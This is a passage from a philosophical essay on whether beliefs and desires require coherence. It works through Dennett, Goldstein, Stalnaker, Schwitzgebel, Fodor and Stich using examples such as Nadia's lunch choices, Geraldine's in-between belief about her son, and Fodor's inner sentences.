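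Even then, two profiles could do equally well. Dennett imagines two interpreters, Brown and Jones, who agree about most of what a woman named Ella believes and wants but sometimes make different predictions. In his most serious example, Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown is right, Jones can treat his mistake as one of the errors he expected to make, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks both interpretations could predict her well in the long run, and that no deeper fact would settle which one gave her real beliefs.

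The more often someone's choices depart from two profiles of beliefs and desires, the more those profiles can differ about what she would choose. Whenever they differ on a two-way choice, she departs from one of them. So if Nadia departs from each profile in 5% of her choices, the profiles can differ on at most 10% of them. If she departs from each in 40%, they can differ on up to 80%. As behaviour becomes less coherent, what someone believes and wants may therefore become indeterminate well before it stops being useful to attribute beliefs and desires at all.

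### Noise, bias and other mechanisms

Goldstein distinguishes two explanations of behaviour that often, but not always, looks like maximising expected utility. The first is maximisation plus noise, as in an organism that maximises expected utility with probability 0.95 in each decision and otherwise chooses at random. Countless small disturbances cause the random choices, and no theory of these disturbances improves on saying that the organism more or less maximises. When it has two options, half its random choices will happen to maximise expected utility, so it will fail to maximise in only about 2.5% of cases. Recording these failures in 1,000 choices would take about 169 bits.

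Goldstein's second explanation is maximisation plus specific mechanisms, such as the biases that psychologists have proposed to explain people's mistakes about probability. Suppose 40 of Nadia's 50 departures were among the 100 lunches she bought after 3 p.m. An interpreter who takes the time into account can record all her departures in about 176 bits instead of 286. If she departs because she chooses the bigger dish when she is very hungry, that mechanism is worth adding to her profile as long as it takes fewer than 110 bits to state.

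Discovering the bias does not make the simpler profile false. In another of Dennett's examples, Jones makes money by betting on a simple pattern and accepting many errors, while Brown finds a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise. Brown makes fewer errors but does more work for each bet. Dennett says both patterns are real, and Jones may even get richer than Brown. Goldstein thinks an interpretationist can plausibly attribute beliefs and desires whether the departures come from noise or biases.

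But sometimes a different mechanism explains both the choices that fit the profile and the ones that don't. Suppose Nadia departs from her profile in 200 of her 1,000 choices. Describing her choices with the profile and its exceptions takes 822 bits, which is still fewer than the 1,000 needed to list them all. Now suppose she always takes the dish on the left, and the canteen puts the dish her profile favours there 80% of the time. The rule "take the dish on the left" needs perhaps 20 bits and has no exceptions. The pattern described by her profile is still real by Dennett's definition, because that description is shorter than the list, but it is no longer a good reason to think that she cares about the price of lunch. Goldstein argues that language models are in this position, because the probabilities they assign to possible next words explain their outputs better than beliefs and desires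 would.

### Would neuroscience displace belief?

A complete account of an ordinary customer's brain would presumably predict her choices without exceptions too. If a better lower-level explanation always ruled out beliefs and desires, advances in neuroscience could show that nobody has any.

Robert Nozick put a similar objection to Dennett. Martians intelligent enough to predict everything we do from the movements of particles would not need the intentional stance, so it might seem that we are believers only from the point of view of less intelligent observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would still miss something objective. They could predict the exact finger movements and sounds with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors. But unless they saw that many other movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market, they would miss a real pattern in what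 people do.

Dennett then imagines a contest between a Martian and a human who both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Her caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the whole journey, including how the car will brake to avoid a collision five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to anyone who didn't know about beliefs and desires.

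New situations show how neuroscience differs from the rule about the left-hand dish. If the canteen moved the cheap dish to the right, Nadia's profile would predict that she would still choose it, the rule would predict that she wouldn't, and the profile would turn out to be wrong. An account of an ordinary customer's brain would make the same prediction as her profile, that she would look for the cheap dish wherever it was, and would also explain how she found it. A lower-level explanation undermines explanations by belief and desire when it predicts that they will fail in cases where they ought to work, but not when it explains why they succeed.

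The brain might contain nothing that resembles the profile. Dennett illustrates this with another set of frames. He scattered black dots most densely around five evenly spaced lines, then repeatedly picked a strip of three dots at random and gave all three the majority colour. Rough black bars with fairly sharp edges emerged, although no step specified where the edges should be. Similarly, Nadia's choices could approximate those of someone maximising expected utility even if no part of her brain performs an expected-utility calculation that noise then disrupts.

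The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to discover a pattern so much better than the one we describe with beliefs and desires that people will abandon the old description, except perhaps in everyday life. Dennett admits this could happen but would bet against it. A description that tracked every neuron would be more accurate, but it would be hardly any shorter than a complete list of the facts, and almost nobody could use it. This reply seems weaker than his reply about the Martians, because how much calculation is too much depends on who has to do it, and the Martians could do all of it. But even they could ask which changes in a stockbroker's movements would leave the market unaffected, and the answer would not depend on how clever they were.

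### The lemonade seller

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) objects that Dennett cannot describe irrational people. Dennett's interpreter attributes the beliefs and desires that a subject ought to have, and nobody ought to get sums wrong or hold contradictory beliefs. But when a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich first thinks that the boy isn't yet very good at arithmetic, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat. We also attribute irrational desires, as in Stich's example of a man who buys and eats a chocolate bar knowing that his allergy will give him a week of painful hives. Stich argues that psychologists' research on mistakes in reasoning would make no sense if we could attribute only rational attitudes.

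Stich finds two responses in Dennett's work. On what he calls the hard line, serious irrationality forces us to give up the intentional stance and predict people's behaviour from how they function. This is implausible for a boy who is bad at sums. On the soft line, we attribute beliefs and desires to imperfect agents with specific weaknesses, such as a poor memory. Dennett doubted this approach in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he compared setting a permitted level of error to adding a chess rule that allows up to a certain number of illegal moves per game.

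The comparison gives us good reason not to count mistakes as correct reasoning, but little reason to deny that people who make them have beliefs. If two players discover after a game that one of them moved a bishop illegally, they will conclude that the game was flawed but still chess.

In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, his reply to Stich, Dennett considered a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents and gives 11 cents in change for a quarter. If we point out the mistake, we expect him to be surprised, to blush and to hand over the other two cents. We expect surprise because we think he believed he had given the right change, and a blush because we think he doesn't want to cheat his customers. We can make sense of the mistake only by attributing many other attitudes that fit together. Dennett also denied that by "rational" he meant perfectly consistent or able to see everything that follows from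 one's beliefs.

This explains why the boy's mistake doesn't cast doubt on whether he has beliefs. But it also concedes much of what Stich wanted. Given the price and the coin, the boy ought not to believe that he gave the right change, so an interpreter who attributes that belief to him has accepted the soft line.

Stich proposes that we compare other people with ourselves instead of with an ideal. When we say that someone believes it is raining, we mean that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "it is raining", and part of that similarity is that he draws similar conclusions from it. This explains why some mistakes puzzle us more than others. Stich imagines Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Otto says that he saw the light, remembered the instructions and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation.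 Because we can't imagine making this mistake ourselves, we look for a hidden motive. The proposal is much like Grandy's principle of humanity. It also makes it hard to see how a creature very unlike us could have beliefs.

Some later critics of Dennett have suggested keeping his demand for successful prediction and dropping the assumption of rationality. If a man is standing under a tree in the rain, we could say that he wants to stay dry, or that he wants to get wet but is irrationally staying under the tree. We prefer the first explanation because we can use it to predict what else he will do, such as put up an umbrella if he has to leave. We can predict almost nothing from the second unless we know how his irrationality works. We don't need a special rule against attributing irrationality, because scientists in every field prefer theories that predict more.

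On this view, we have discovered that people are largely rational, and an interpretation of someone doesn't have to make them so. If someone's mistakes follow a pattern, the best theory may describe that pattern and attribute irrational beliefs to them. Dennett sometimes argued that natural selection would favour creatures with mostly true beliefs and sound methods of reasoning. Stich replied that an animal that once fell ill after eating something might do best to treat all similar food as poisonous, even if most of it is safe. Both arguments can count as evidence about how rational evolved creatures are, and neither has to settle the question before we look at what those creatures do.

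Dropping the assumption may change less than it seems. Someone who went against Nadia's profile in 950 of 1,000 choices would be as easy to describe as someone who went against it in 50. But an interpreter would have no reason to say that he wanted cheap lunches and kept irrationally buying expensive ones, because it would be simpler to say that he liked expensive lunches. To justify calling him irrational, she would need other evidence that he wanted to save money, such as complaints about his bills or attempts to borrow from friends. He would have to be rational enough in those activities for them to count as evidence.

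## Where do dispositionalists draw the line?

For an interpretationist, Nadia wants cheap lunches if attributing that desire to her makes the best sense of what she does. A dispositionalist leaves out the interpreter and says that wanting cheap lunches consists in being disposed to behave in certain ways, and on some versions to think and feel in certain ways too. The question about coherence is then how well a person's dispositions must fit together to count as a belief or a desire.

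### Acting as if something were so

In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker defines belief and desire together, so that people are disposed to do what would tend to satisfy their desires if all their beliefs were true. Suppose Priya walks to platform 2 at ten past eight. She may want to catch the 8.15 and think that it leaves from platform 2, or she may want to miss it and think that it leaves from platform 1. To tell which, we look at what else she is disposed to do. If she would run to platform 5 when the departure board changed to 5, only the first description fits. We are looking for one set of beliefs and one set of desires that together fit all her dispositions.

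Priya's beliefs must also be consistent, because Stalnaker's definitions depend on which actions would satisfy her desires in a world where everything she believes is true. If she believes that the train leaves only from platform 2 and that it leaves only from platform 5, there is no such world, so there is no fact about which actions would satisfy her desires in it.

By Marcus's definition, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote from a 1990 paper, a person believes something if and only if, given her desires, needs and surroundings, she is disposed to act as if it were the case. What counts as acting as if the train left from platform 2 depends on whether Priya wants to catch it. It also depends on what else she believes. If she wants to catch the train but wrongly thinks platform 2 is upstairs, she will act on her belief about the train by climbing the stairs.

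Both accounts allow lapses. Priya may turn the wrong way one morning because she is half asleep and still be disposed to go to platform 2. But if she turned the wrong way on half of all mornings, and nothing distinguished those mornings from the others, she would not be disposed to go to platform 2. On these accounts, she would therefore not believe that her train leaves from there.

Creatures with very simple minds can meet this requirement. Stalnaker (2012), in *The Problem of Deduction*, uses the same pattern of belief and desire to explain both human inquiry and the unreflective behaviour of dogs and children. The dog barking up the oak tree is doing what would help it catch the cat if the cat were up there, though Davidson denied that the dog has any beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that even a simple program trained by reinforcement learning could qualify if it responded to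 changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals.

### Believing whatever follows

Stalnaker also had a theory of the content of beliefs, and it demands much more coherence. He represents a person's beliefs at a given time as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The set contains every world that could be the actual one as far as her beliefs go. She believes something if it is true in every world in the set.

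Suppose someone has eaten the last biscuit, and Omar knows that it was Ann, Ben or Cal, acting alone. If we ignore everything else, his set contains three worlds. When he learns that Ann was away, he drops one of them, and when he learns that Ben was asleep, he drops another. "Cal ate it" is now true in every world left, so Omar believes it. Ruling out Ann and Ben was enough for him to believe this, with no further inference.

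This holds for any belief. If a claim is true in every world in the set, then anything it entails is also true in every one of those worlds. Beliefs of this kind are therefore closed under entailment, which means the person believes everything that follows from them. They are also consistent unless the set is empty, because no claim is true in the same world as its negation. If the set were empty, it would contain no world where any claim is false, so the person would believe everything, and there would be no world in which her actions could satisfy her desires.

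Closure does no harm in Omar's case, but it does in a sudoku. The rules and the printed numbers determine what goes in every blank square. So according to the possible-worlds theory, a woman who believes the rules and has read the numbers believes the whole solution before she starts. Yet she is disposed to leave most of the squares blank for half an hour and to write a 7 where a 4 belongs. By Stalnaker's definition of belief, she does not believe that the square contains a 4. Arithmetic is a worse case, because "2 + 2 = 4" and "17 × 19 = 323" are both true in every possible world, so on this theory anyone who believes the first believes the second. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* calls these difficulties the problem of deduction and the problem of logical omniscience.

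*In Defence of Logical Omniscience* describes Stalnaker's two-part solution. First, he treats ignorance of mathematics as ignorance about language. A child who can't multiply 17 by 19 doesn't know that the sentence "17 × 19 = 323" expresses a truth, and she can fail to know this because the symbols could have meant something else. Second, he holds that people who make a deduction are combining dispositions that were previously separate, which requires him to divide a mind into several belief states.

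In *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, Soysal defends the first part but admits that it still credits people with too much knowledge, because beliefs about sentences are also closed under entailment. If the child knows what each symbol means and how the symbols combine, that knowledge entails that the sentence is true. Soysal also doubts that division can explain every case, since a chess player can keep the rules and the position in mind together and still not see the winning move.

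A similar problem arises for desires. Jo wants the police to recover her stolen bicycle. They can do so only if someone stole it, but she doesn't want anyone to have stolen it. Stalnaker counts as desired only those consequences that distinguish between the alternatives relevant to the desire. Someone stole the bicycle in all the alternatives Jo is considering, so she doesn't count as wanting the theft.

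Dispositionalism doesn't by itself require closure. A follower of Marcus could say that the sudoku player is disposed to act as if the rules hold and as if the printed numbers are where they are, but not as if the blank square contains a 4. The closure requirement comes from representing beliefs as sets of worlds. Giving up consistency is harder for a dispositionalist, because nobody can be disposed to act in the same circumstances both as if the train leaves from platform 2 and as if it doesn't.

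### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares beliefs to character traits. We expect a hot-tempered man to respond angrily to minor provocations, to cool off slowly after a fight, and to feel frustrated as soon as he can't get his way. Schwitzgebel calls a cluster of dispositions like this a dispositional stereotype, and he thinks that being hot-tempered is nothing more than matching it. Believing that there is beer in the fridge is likewise a matter of matching a stereotype, which contains three kinds of disposition:

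- behavioural dispositions, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer
- phenomenal dispositions, or dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise if the beer has gone
- cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that there is beer in the house

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. The more of them a person has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more accurate it is to say that she has the belief. Some deviations don't count against her having it. A stingy host may believe there is beer in his fridge but never offer any to his guests. But Schwitzgebel thinks poor reasoning is a weaker excuse than stinginess, and tends to make it vague what the person believes.

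He describes a woman named Geraldine, whose teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. Over lunch, she criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs, and she sincerely denies that Adam has any such problem. When her husband worries about Adam, she defends him. But when Adam comes home late at night with bloodshot eyes, she feels afraid and suspicious, and when she accuses him of smoking, she sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would sincerely take it back.

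Geraldine matches part of the stereotype for believing that Adam smokes and part of the stereotype for believing that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel says that she is in between believing and failing to believe that he smokes. Which description of her is useful depends on why we are asking. If her husband wants to know how she will react when he raises the subject at dinner, telling him that she thinks Adam is innocent would help. Telling Adam the same thing would mislead him if he wants to know whether he can come home at two in the morning smelling of smoke.

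Geraldine is quite confident of one answer at lunch and of the opposite at night, so a steady credence of about 0.6 that Adam smokes doesn't describe her. With that credence, she would hesitate whenever the subject came up. Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-between believing» and degrees of belief*, argues that degrees of belief can still account for such cases. According to *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he thinks that a similar character, Juliet, flips back and forth between two opinions about whether the races are equally intelligent. Geraldine's credence might likewise be low at lunch and high at night. Schwitzgebel replies by asking what she believes in the afternoon, when she is busy with a client's account and isn't thinking about Adam. She would become confident either way, depending on what reminded her of him, and no single number captures this.

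On this view there is no threshold. Someone with all the dispositions in the stereotype for a belief has that belief, someone with none of them doesn't, and everyone else has it to some extent.

### The coherence in the stereotype

The stereotypes require some coherence. Each includes a disposition to draw conclusions from the belief, so a person who never drew any would match every stereotype less well. The stereotypes for opposite beliefs also contain opposite dispositions, so nobody can fully match both, just as nobody can be thoroughly shy and thoroughly outgoing. Davidson thought that a man could believe both that he is bald and that he is not, as long as he kept the two beliefs apart. Schwitzgebel would say that Geraldine can't accurately be described as having either of two opposite beliefs.

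Schwitzgebel adds that a stereotype describes how people ought to think as well as how they usually do. We feel that Geraldine would stop deviating if she reasoned things through. Other deviations may seem strange to us but involve no mistake in reasoning, such as when a man feels no disappointment on learning that something he had counted on is false. Desires are less answerable to reason than beliefs, but we still expect them to follow a pattern. If a woman loves ice cream on some days and detests it on others, and nothing explains the difference, we want to know whether she "really" likes it, but there may be no answer.

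The account also relies on coherence in the rest of a person's mind. Schwitzgebel notes that if cases like Geraldine's were the norm, the stereotypes would have little purpose, since they are useful only because people with some of the dispositions in a stereotype usually have many of the others. In describing Geraldine, he assumes that she disapproves of drugs, recognises her son and knows what bloodshot eyes can mean. If all these attitudes were as mixed as her opinion about Adam, we could not describe her as having many in-between beliefs, because we could not say which beliefs she was in between. Schwitzgebel accepts that as deviations spread, it can become indeterminate which stereotypes a person is deviating from.

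### The human rate

Goldstein suggests that a system might be coherent enough for Schwitzgebel's purposes if it made mistakes at the human rate. *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel 2013) gives this idea some support, because it grounds the stereotypes in patterns that ordinary people regard as characteristic of an attitude. Ordinary people are used to one another's mistakes, so mistakes should not stop them from attributing attitudes to a system that makes no more than people do.

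However, the human rate depends on the problem. Most people fail Wason's card problem about vowels but solve the version about beer, so any comparison would have to give people and the system the same problems.

The kind of mistake also matters. Suppose Ada and Bert each try ten hard reasoning problems and ten easy ones. Ada gets eight of the hard ones wrong and Bert gets eight of the easy ones wrong, so each has an error rate of 40%. Ada is like most people. Bert can solve Wason's problem about vowels, but when he sees beer in the fridge he usually fails to conclude that there is beer in the house. His mistakes affect conclusions central to the stereotypes of everyday beliefs, and they follow no pattern we recognise from other people. He therefore matches those stereotypes much less well than Ada does.

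The human rate also couldn't be what makes a level of coherence sufficient. If everyone's reasoning deteriorated until we were all like Bert, each of us would still match the human rate, but the stereotypes would have lost most of their use. A better version of Goldstein's suggestion is that a system is coherent enough if it makes the same sorts of mistakes as people do now, about as often, and on the same problems. This seems sufficient for the coherence that the stereotypes require. It isn't necessary, because toddlers are much less coherent than adults and still match many stereotypes closely.

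### Are there any stereotypes?

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that most beliefs have no stereotype to match, because what a belief leads someone to do depends on everything else in her mind. Most people who think that a cup contains hemlock will not drink from it, but Socrates did. The belief that it is raining seems to have a stereotype only because most people want to stay dry. The belief that it is 6.30 a.m. makes one person jump out of bed and another go back to sleep, and a list of its possible effects would have to include what people do at airports, on motorways and on battlefields. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena leads most people to do little except say so when asked, and only if they want to be informative.

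Schwitzgebel can accept that beliefs work together with other attitudes, because he isn't trying to define belief without mentioning other mental states. The stereotype for believing that it is 6.30 can therefore include getting up if one wants to catch an early train. The belief about Napoleon also has more effects than Moore and Botterill allow. Someone who has it is disposed to conclude that Napoleon died on an island and to feel surprised on reading that he died in Paris.

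Moore and Botterill would answer that such a list never ends. Schwitzgebel agrees, but says we can extend it to beliefs that nobody has considered, such as the belief that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard. Nobody has learned a stereotype for that belief, so presumably we work out what it would make sense for someone who had it to do, think and feel, given whatever else she believes and wants. If so, we need coherence to work out what else belongs in the stereotype, such as surprise and assertion, and Schwitzgebel is closer to Stalnaker and Davidson than he first appears.

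### What causes the behaviour?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, object that dispositions can't explain how beliefs cause anything. Fragility alone never breaks a glass, because something has to hit it. They argue that a disposition to fetch beer likewise produces no behaviour without some mental event. A dispositionalist might say that the cause is whatever state underlies the disposition. If that state is neural, they reply that no kind of brain state reliably corresponds to a given belief. If it is a mental representation, they think dispositionalism has turned into representationalism. They add that Schwitzgebel himself counts drawing conclusions among the dispositions, and that when someone draws a conclusion, one belief causes another.

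A dispositionalist can agree that inner states cause behaviour without identifying beliefs with those states. Glass and biscuits are both fragile, although they break for different reasons, and two people could share a belief that their brains realise in different ways. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel complains that representationalists commit themselves to too much about the mind's inner workings. This is a reasonable defence of dispositionalism as an account of what belief is, but it doesn't explain why the dispositions in a stereotype usually occur together. Representationalists can point to a stored representation that produces them all.

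Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment from the 1950s on sorting playing cards. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. This is a serious problem for Stalnaker. Both instructions pick out the same cards in every world where the pack is normal, so on the possible-worlds theory both groups had the same belief about what to do. Schwitzgebel could say that the groups matched different stereotypes, since they probably said different things to themselves as they sorted. He would still have to explain why one group was slower.

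### Is "in between" an answer?

Calling Geraldine's belief "in between" sounds to some critics like a refusal to say what she believes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think she has two contradictory beliefs, stored separately and retrieved on different occasions. Moore and Botterill complain that Schwitzgebel's label covers cases that have little in common. They say a man who can remember an old friend's name only when he sees it on a list still has the name stored in his brain but has trouble retrieving it. But they think Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend religion in debates, has conflicting beliefs.

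Schwitzgebel does distinguish such cases, listing common patterns such as partial forgetting, self-deception, and what he calls unreflective inconsistency, in which someone fails to make an obvious connection. A careful description of a person will include which pattern she fits. He denies only that a further question remains about what she really believes once we know all her dispositions. If we know how Geraldine will react at lunch, at night and with her therapist, then "yes, she believes it" gives us no new information and might lead us to expect the wrong reaction at lunch. This seems a good answer to the question of what she believes. How she came to have such mixed dispositions is a separate question, and separately stored beliefs might be part of the explanation.

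### The street and the railway

On Stalnaker's theory, a single belief state that contained Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton would contain every other belief as well, so Lewis must have had more than one belief state, each of them consistent.

Schwitzgebel's account doesn't require this. Lewis would presumably have told a visitor that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, relied on this to find his way, and been surprised by a map that showed otherwise. But he was not disposed to combine this belief with his belief that the street and the railway were parallel, and conclude that the railway ran east-west too. His inconsistency was unreflective and ended when he put the beliefs together. He came close to matching the stereotype for each of the three beliefs, so for most purposes we can accurately say that he held them all. If someone had needed him to draw the street and the railway on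 one map, the missing conclusion would have mattered more, and we would do better to say that he was in between believing and not believing.

The imagined Lewis, who is muddled about every street and sets off in a new direction each time he wants to go home, doesn't fit the stereotype for any belief about which way a street runs. He didn't stop having such beliefs at any particular street, because each new muddle made him fit the stereotypes slightly less well. His wish to go home comes and goes, like the woman's liking for ice cream. When he turns left at the corner, we can't say whether he is wrong about where his house is or doesn't want to go there.

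## Do representationalists need coherence at all?

A representationalist would try to settle what the imagined Lewis believes by looking inside his head. If he has stored a representation that his house is to the left, he believes it is, even if he turns right. But he could have stored the opposite as well, just as someone can write on one page of a notebook that Nassau Street runs east-west and on another that it runs north-south. If beliefs are like sentences in a notebook, a mind could apparently be thoroughly incoherent and still have many beliefs.

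### Sentences in the head

Fodor thought that beliefs were like sentences. As Klempner explains, Fodor held that someone who believes that snow is white stands in a certain computational relation to a sentence in an inner code. Part of the brain realises this sentence, much as ink on a page realises a sentence of English. Philosophers say for short that the sentence is in the person's "belief box". They mean that the mind uses the sentence in the way it uses beliefs, not that the box is a place in the brain.

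One of Fodor's reasons was that anyone who can believe that John loves Mary can also believe that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts have parts that a thinker can rearrange. The same structure allows a mind to reason mechanically. A system with "P" and "if P then Q" among its inner sentences can add "Q" regardless of what either sentence is about.

But storing a sentence can't be enough for believing it. In a talk for Big Think, Dennett considers someone whose brain has acquired the isolated sentence that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. We can imagine that the man says so when asked about his family, but can't name the brother and still thinks of himself as an only child. Dennett denies that the man believes he has a brother, because beliefs "cohere in large clumps".

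Fodor could agree. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he named three essential properties of beliefs and desires, which Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote and discuss:

- We can evaluate them by comparing them with the world. Beliefs are true or false, and desires are satisfied or unsatisfied.
- They have causal powers.
- The generalisations implicit in commonsense psychology are "largely true of them".

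The sentences in a printed encyclopedia have the first two properties, since they are true or false and can cause a reader to gasp, but they lack the last one. According to commonsense psychology, people who believe that all mammals breathe air and that whales are mammals tend to conclude that whales breathe air. An encyclopedia that contains both premises won't gain the conclusion unless an editor adds it.

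Fodor's requirement about commonsense generalisations reintroduces coherence as a constraint on how inner states cause one another. A belief must tend to produce the conclusions that follow from it and to combine with desires to produce suitable actions. These claims describe what usually happens, not what people ought to think. Fodor asked for little consistency, because the relevant commonsense generalisation is only that people who notice a contradiction in their beliefs tend to give up at least one of them. A person could have many unnoticed contradictions and still satisfy this generalisation.

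### How much is "largely"?

We can't tell whether the generalisations are largely true of someone just by counting how often they hold. Suppose there are ten. One mind conforms to each of them nine times out of ten. Another always conforms to nine of them but never to the tenth, which is that people do what they think will get them what they want. If each generalisation applies equally often, both minds conform 90% of the time. But the second never acts on its beliefs and desires, so it is much less clear that it has any desires.

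The generalisations also hold only if nothing interferes. Sugar dissolves in water, and a lump kept dry by its wrapper is no exception. Similarly, people draw obvious conclusions, and a man who falls asleep before he can draw one is no exception. The generalisations could therefore still be true of a person whose reasoning failed on most occasions, provided that something interfered each time. Like Cohen's appeal to errors of performance, this would excuse any amount of incoherence unless we required independent evidence of the interference. Psychologists might provide such evidence by finding that a person stores two beliefs separately and never retrieves them together.

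Jones and colleagues doubt that scientists will find states with this property. In everyday life we happily say that an adult, a small child and a cat all think that a fat cat is on the mat. But their thoughts have very different causes and effects, so Jones and colleagues expect a serious psychology to classify them separately. Their example also suggests a limit on how much Fodor can require. If the cat shares its owner's belief, "largely true" must be compatible with drawing very few of the owner's conclusions. If Fodor requires more, the cat lacks the belief, and perhaps so does the child.

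### Can a belief keep its content amid chaos?

Fodor rejected the first step of Davidson's argument from content, which is that a belief has its content partly because of its relations to other beliefs. As an atomist about content, he thought an inner symbol could have its meaning independently of the believer's other beliefs. On his theory, the symbol DOG means dog because of how dogs cause it.

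The difficulty is that things other than dogs also cause the symbol, such as a fox at dusk or, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a blow to the head. Why doesn't the symbol mean "dog or blow to the head"? Fodor replied that these other things wouldn't cause the symbol if dogs didn't, but dogs would still cause it even if the other things never did.

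This theory differs from Davidson's on the woman who says "the ice is melting" but denies that ice is cold or solid. If ice causes one of her inner symbols in the right way, Fodor can say that her thoughts are about ice, however little sense they make together.

Inferential-role theories imply that mental states need some coherence to have content. These theories assign content by matching the causal links between mental states to the implications between propositions. Suppose one of your mental states tends to cause a second, and the second a third, but none tends to cause an earlier one. These states could be the beliefs that Rex is a poodle, that Rex is a dog and that Rex is an animal. Three beliefs about a robin would fit equally well, so it takes a much larger network of states to distinguish beliefs about poodles from beliefs about robins. If someone's states cause each other haphazardly,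 no assignment of propositions fits them well, so on these theories they have no content.

Fodor objected that inferential role can't determine truth. Hilary Putnam had imagined a planet exactly like ours, except that a different chemical, XYZ, fills its rivers. Fodor's double there reasons about XYZ just as Fodor reasons about water, so their thoughts have the same inferential role, but Fodor's are about water and his double's are about XYZ. Jones and colleagues reply that inferential role could determine what a thought would be about in any given surroundings, and the actual surroundings could then settle what it is about. This seems a good reply, and it means causal links to the world don't make inferential role redundant. On such a mixed theory, ice might cause the woman's thought without the thought meaning that ice is melting.

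Fodor also worried that inferential-role theories lead to holism, which *Holism, Mental and Semantic* (Block 1996) defines as the view that a belief's content depends on its place in a whole web of beliefs. Suppose two opera lovers say Maria Callas was a better singer than Renata Tebaldi, but only one thinks a certain broadcaster's opinion is relevant. If every such difference changed a belief's content, they would not believe the same thing, and hardly any two people ever would. Psychologists could then make no generalisations about people who share a belief. According to *Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob 2020), Fodor rejected holism for this reason and because he thought it led to relativism.

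Jones and colleagues respond that they know of nobody who has explicitly defended such an extreme holism. On a milder version, two beliefs differ in content only if the beliefs around them differ substantially. Jones and colleagues compare this to classifying species. The further back we trace an echidna's ancestors, the less they resemble echidnas. There is no obvious generation at which to stop using the word "echidna", but biologists still find it useful. Similarly, on the milder version, the woman's thought would gradually stop being about ice as her opinions became stranger. Block also describes an intermediate view, molecularism, on which only a small part of the web matters. A molecularist might say that to think about chasing, someone must connect it with trying to catch, but can be wrong about everything else.

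Of these theories, atomism allows the most incoherence, but it shows only that the woman's inner sentence could mean that ice is melting. She might have the same sentence in her head because she hopes that ice is melting or can't forget a line from a song. For the sentence to be a belief, it must do what beliefs do. So if her mind were chaotic enough, Fodor would have to say that she had meaningful inner sentences but no beliefs.

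### States that lead to few conclusions

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes subdoxastic states, which carry information and help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. In an experiment by Bela Julesz, people looked at random patterns of black and white dots, with a separate pattern for each eye. When the patterns were identical, they looked flat. When Julesz moved a section of one pattern sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it, although viewers couldn't say why. Some state of the visual system must have recorded the difference between the two patterns.

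He thinks they differ from beliefs in two ways. People have no conscious access to them, and they take part in very few inferences. Beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", since almost any belief can lead to almost any other if the person has suitable further beliefs. Suppose an English speaker's brain stores a rule of grammar, and she comes to believe that if this rule is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, though a linguist who believed the rule probably would.

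The stored rule can be true or false and it affects what the speaker says, so it has two of Fodor's three properties. It lacks the third because its isolation prevents the usual generalisations about belief from applying to it. It can therefore fail to be a belief even if it is consistent with everything she believes. For a representationalist, then, a state's connections to other states seem to matter more than its consistency with them. Two contradictory states can both be beliefs if each combines freely with enough others.

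Gilbert Harman thought that the states Stich calls subdoxastic were beliefs. He held that only beliefs take part in inference, and that seeing involves inference all the way from the retina, so even a stimulation of the retina is a belief. Stich accepts that seeing may involve inference, but concludes that states other than beliefs can take part in inference. Even if we called all these states beliefs, we would still need to distinguish those that combine freely in inference from those that don't.

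But the difference may not be sharp. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states people can put into words are less well integrated than we tend to suppose, and that other states are better integrated. One of Stich's examples is a borderline case. Men found a woman more attractive in a photograph that an experimenter had altered to enlarge her pupils, though most could not identify any difference from the original. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked. Stich thinks the question would have led them to form a new belief, but admits that this case is less clear than the others.

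### Believing what one reads

Fodor thought that people form perceptual beliefs by testing hypotheses against everything else they believe. Mandelbaum, who, like Fodor, takes beliefs to be relations to inner representations, argues that forming a belief is a reflex that involves no such test. His view comes from Spinoza's claim that understanding an idea means accepting it. On this view, rejecting the idea is a separate step that takes effort.

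Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, support this with an experiment that Daniel Gilbert and colleagues published in 1993. Participants read crime reports on a screen and then recommended prison sentences. The researchers told them that statements in black were true and statements in red were false. Some false statements made a crime seem worse, and others made it seem less serious. While reading, half the participants also watched a stream of digits and pressed a button whenever they saw a 5.

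People without the extra task recommended about seven years when the false statements made the crime seem worse, and about six when they made it seem less serious. Those who had to watch for digits recommended about 11 and six years in the same two cases. Although they had been warned, the distracted readers treated false statements as evidence. On the Spinozan view, everyone accepted the false statements at first, and the distracted readers had too little attention left to reject them.

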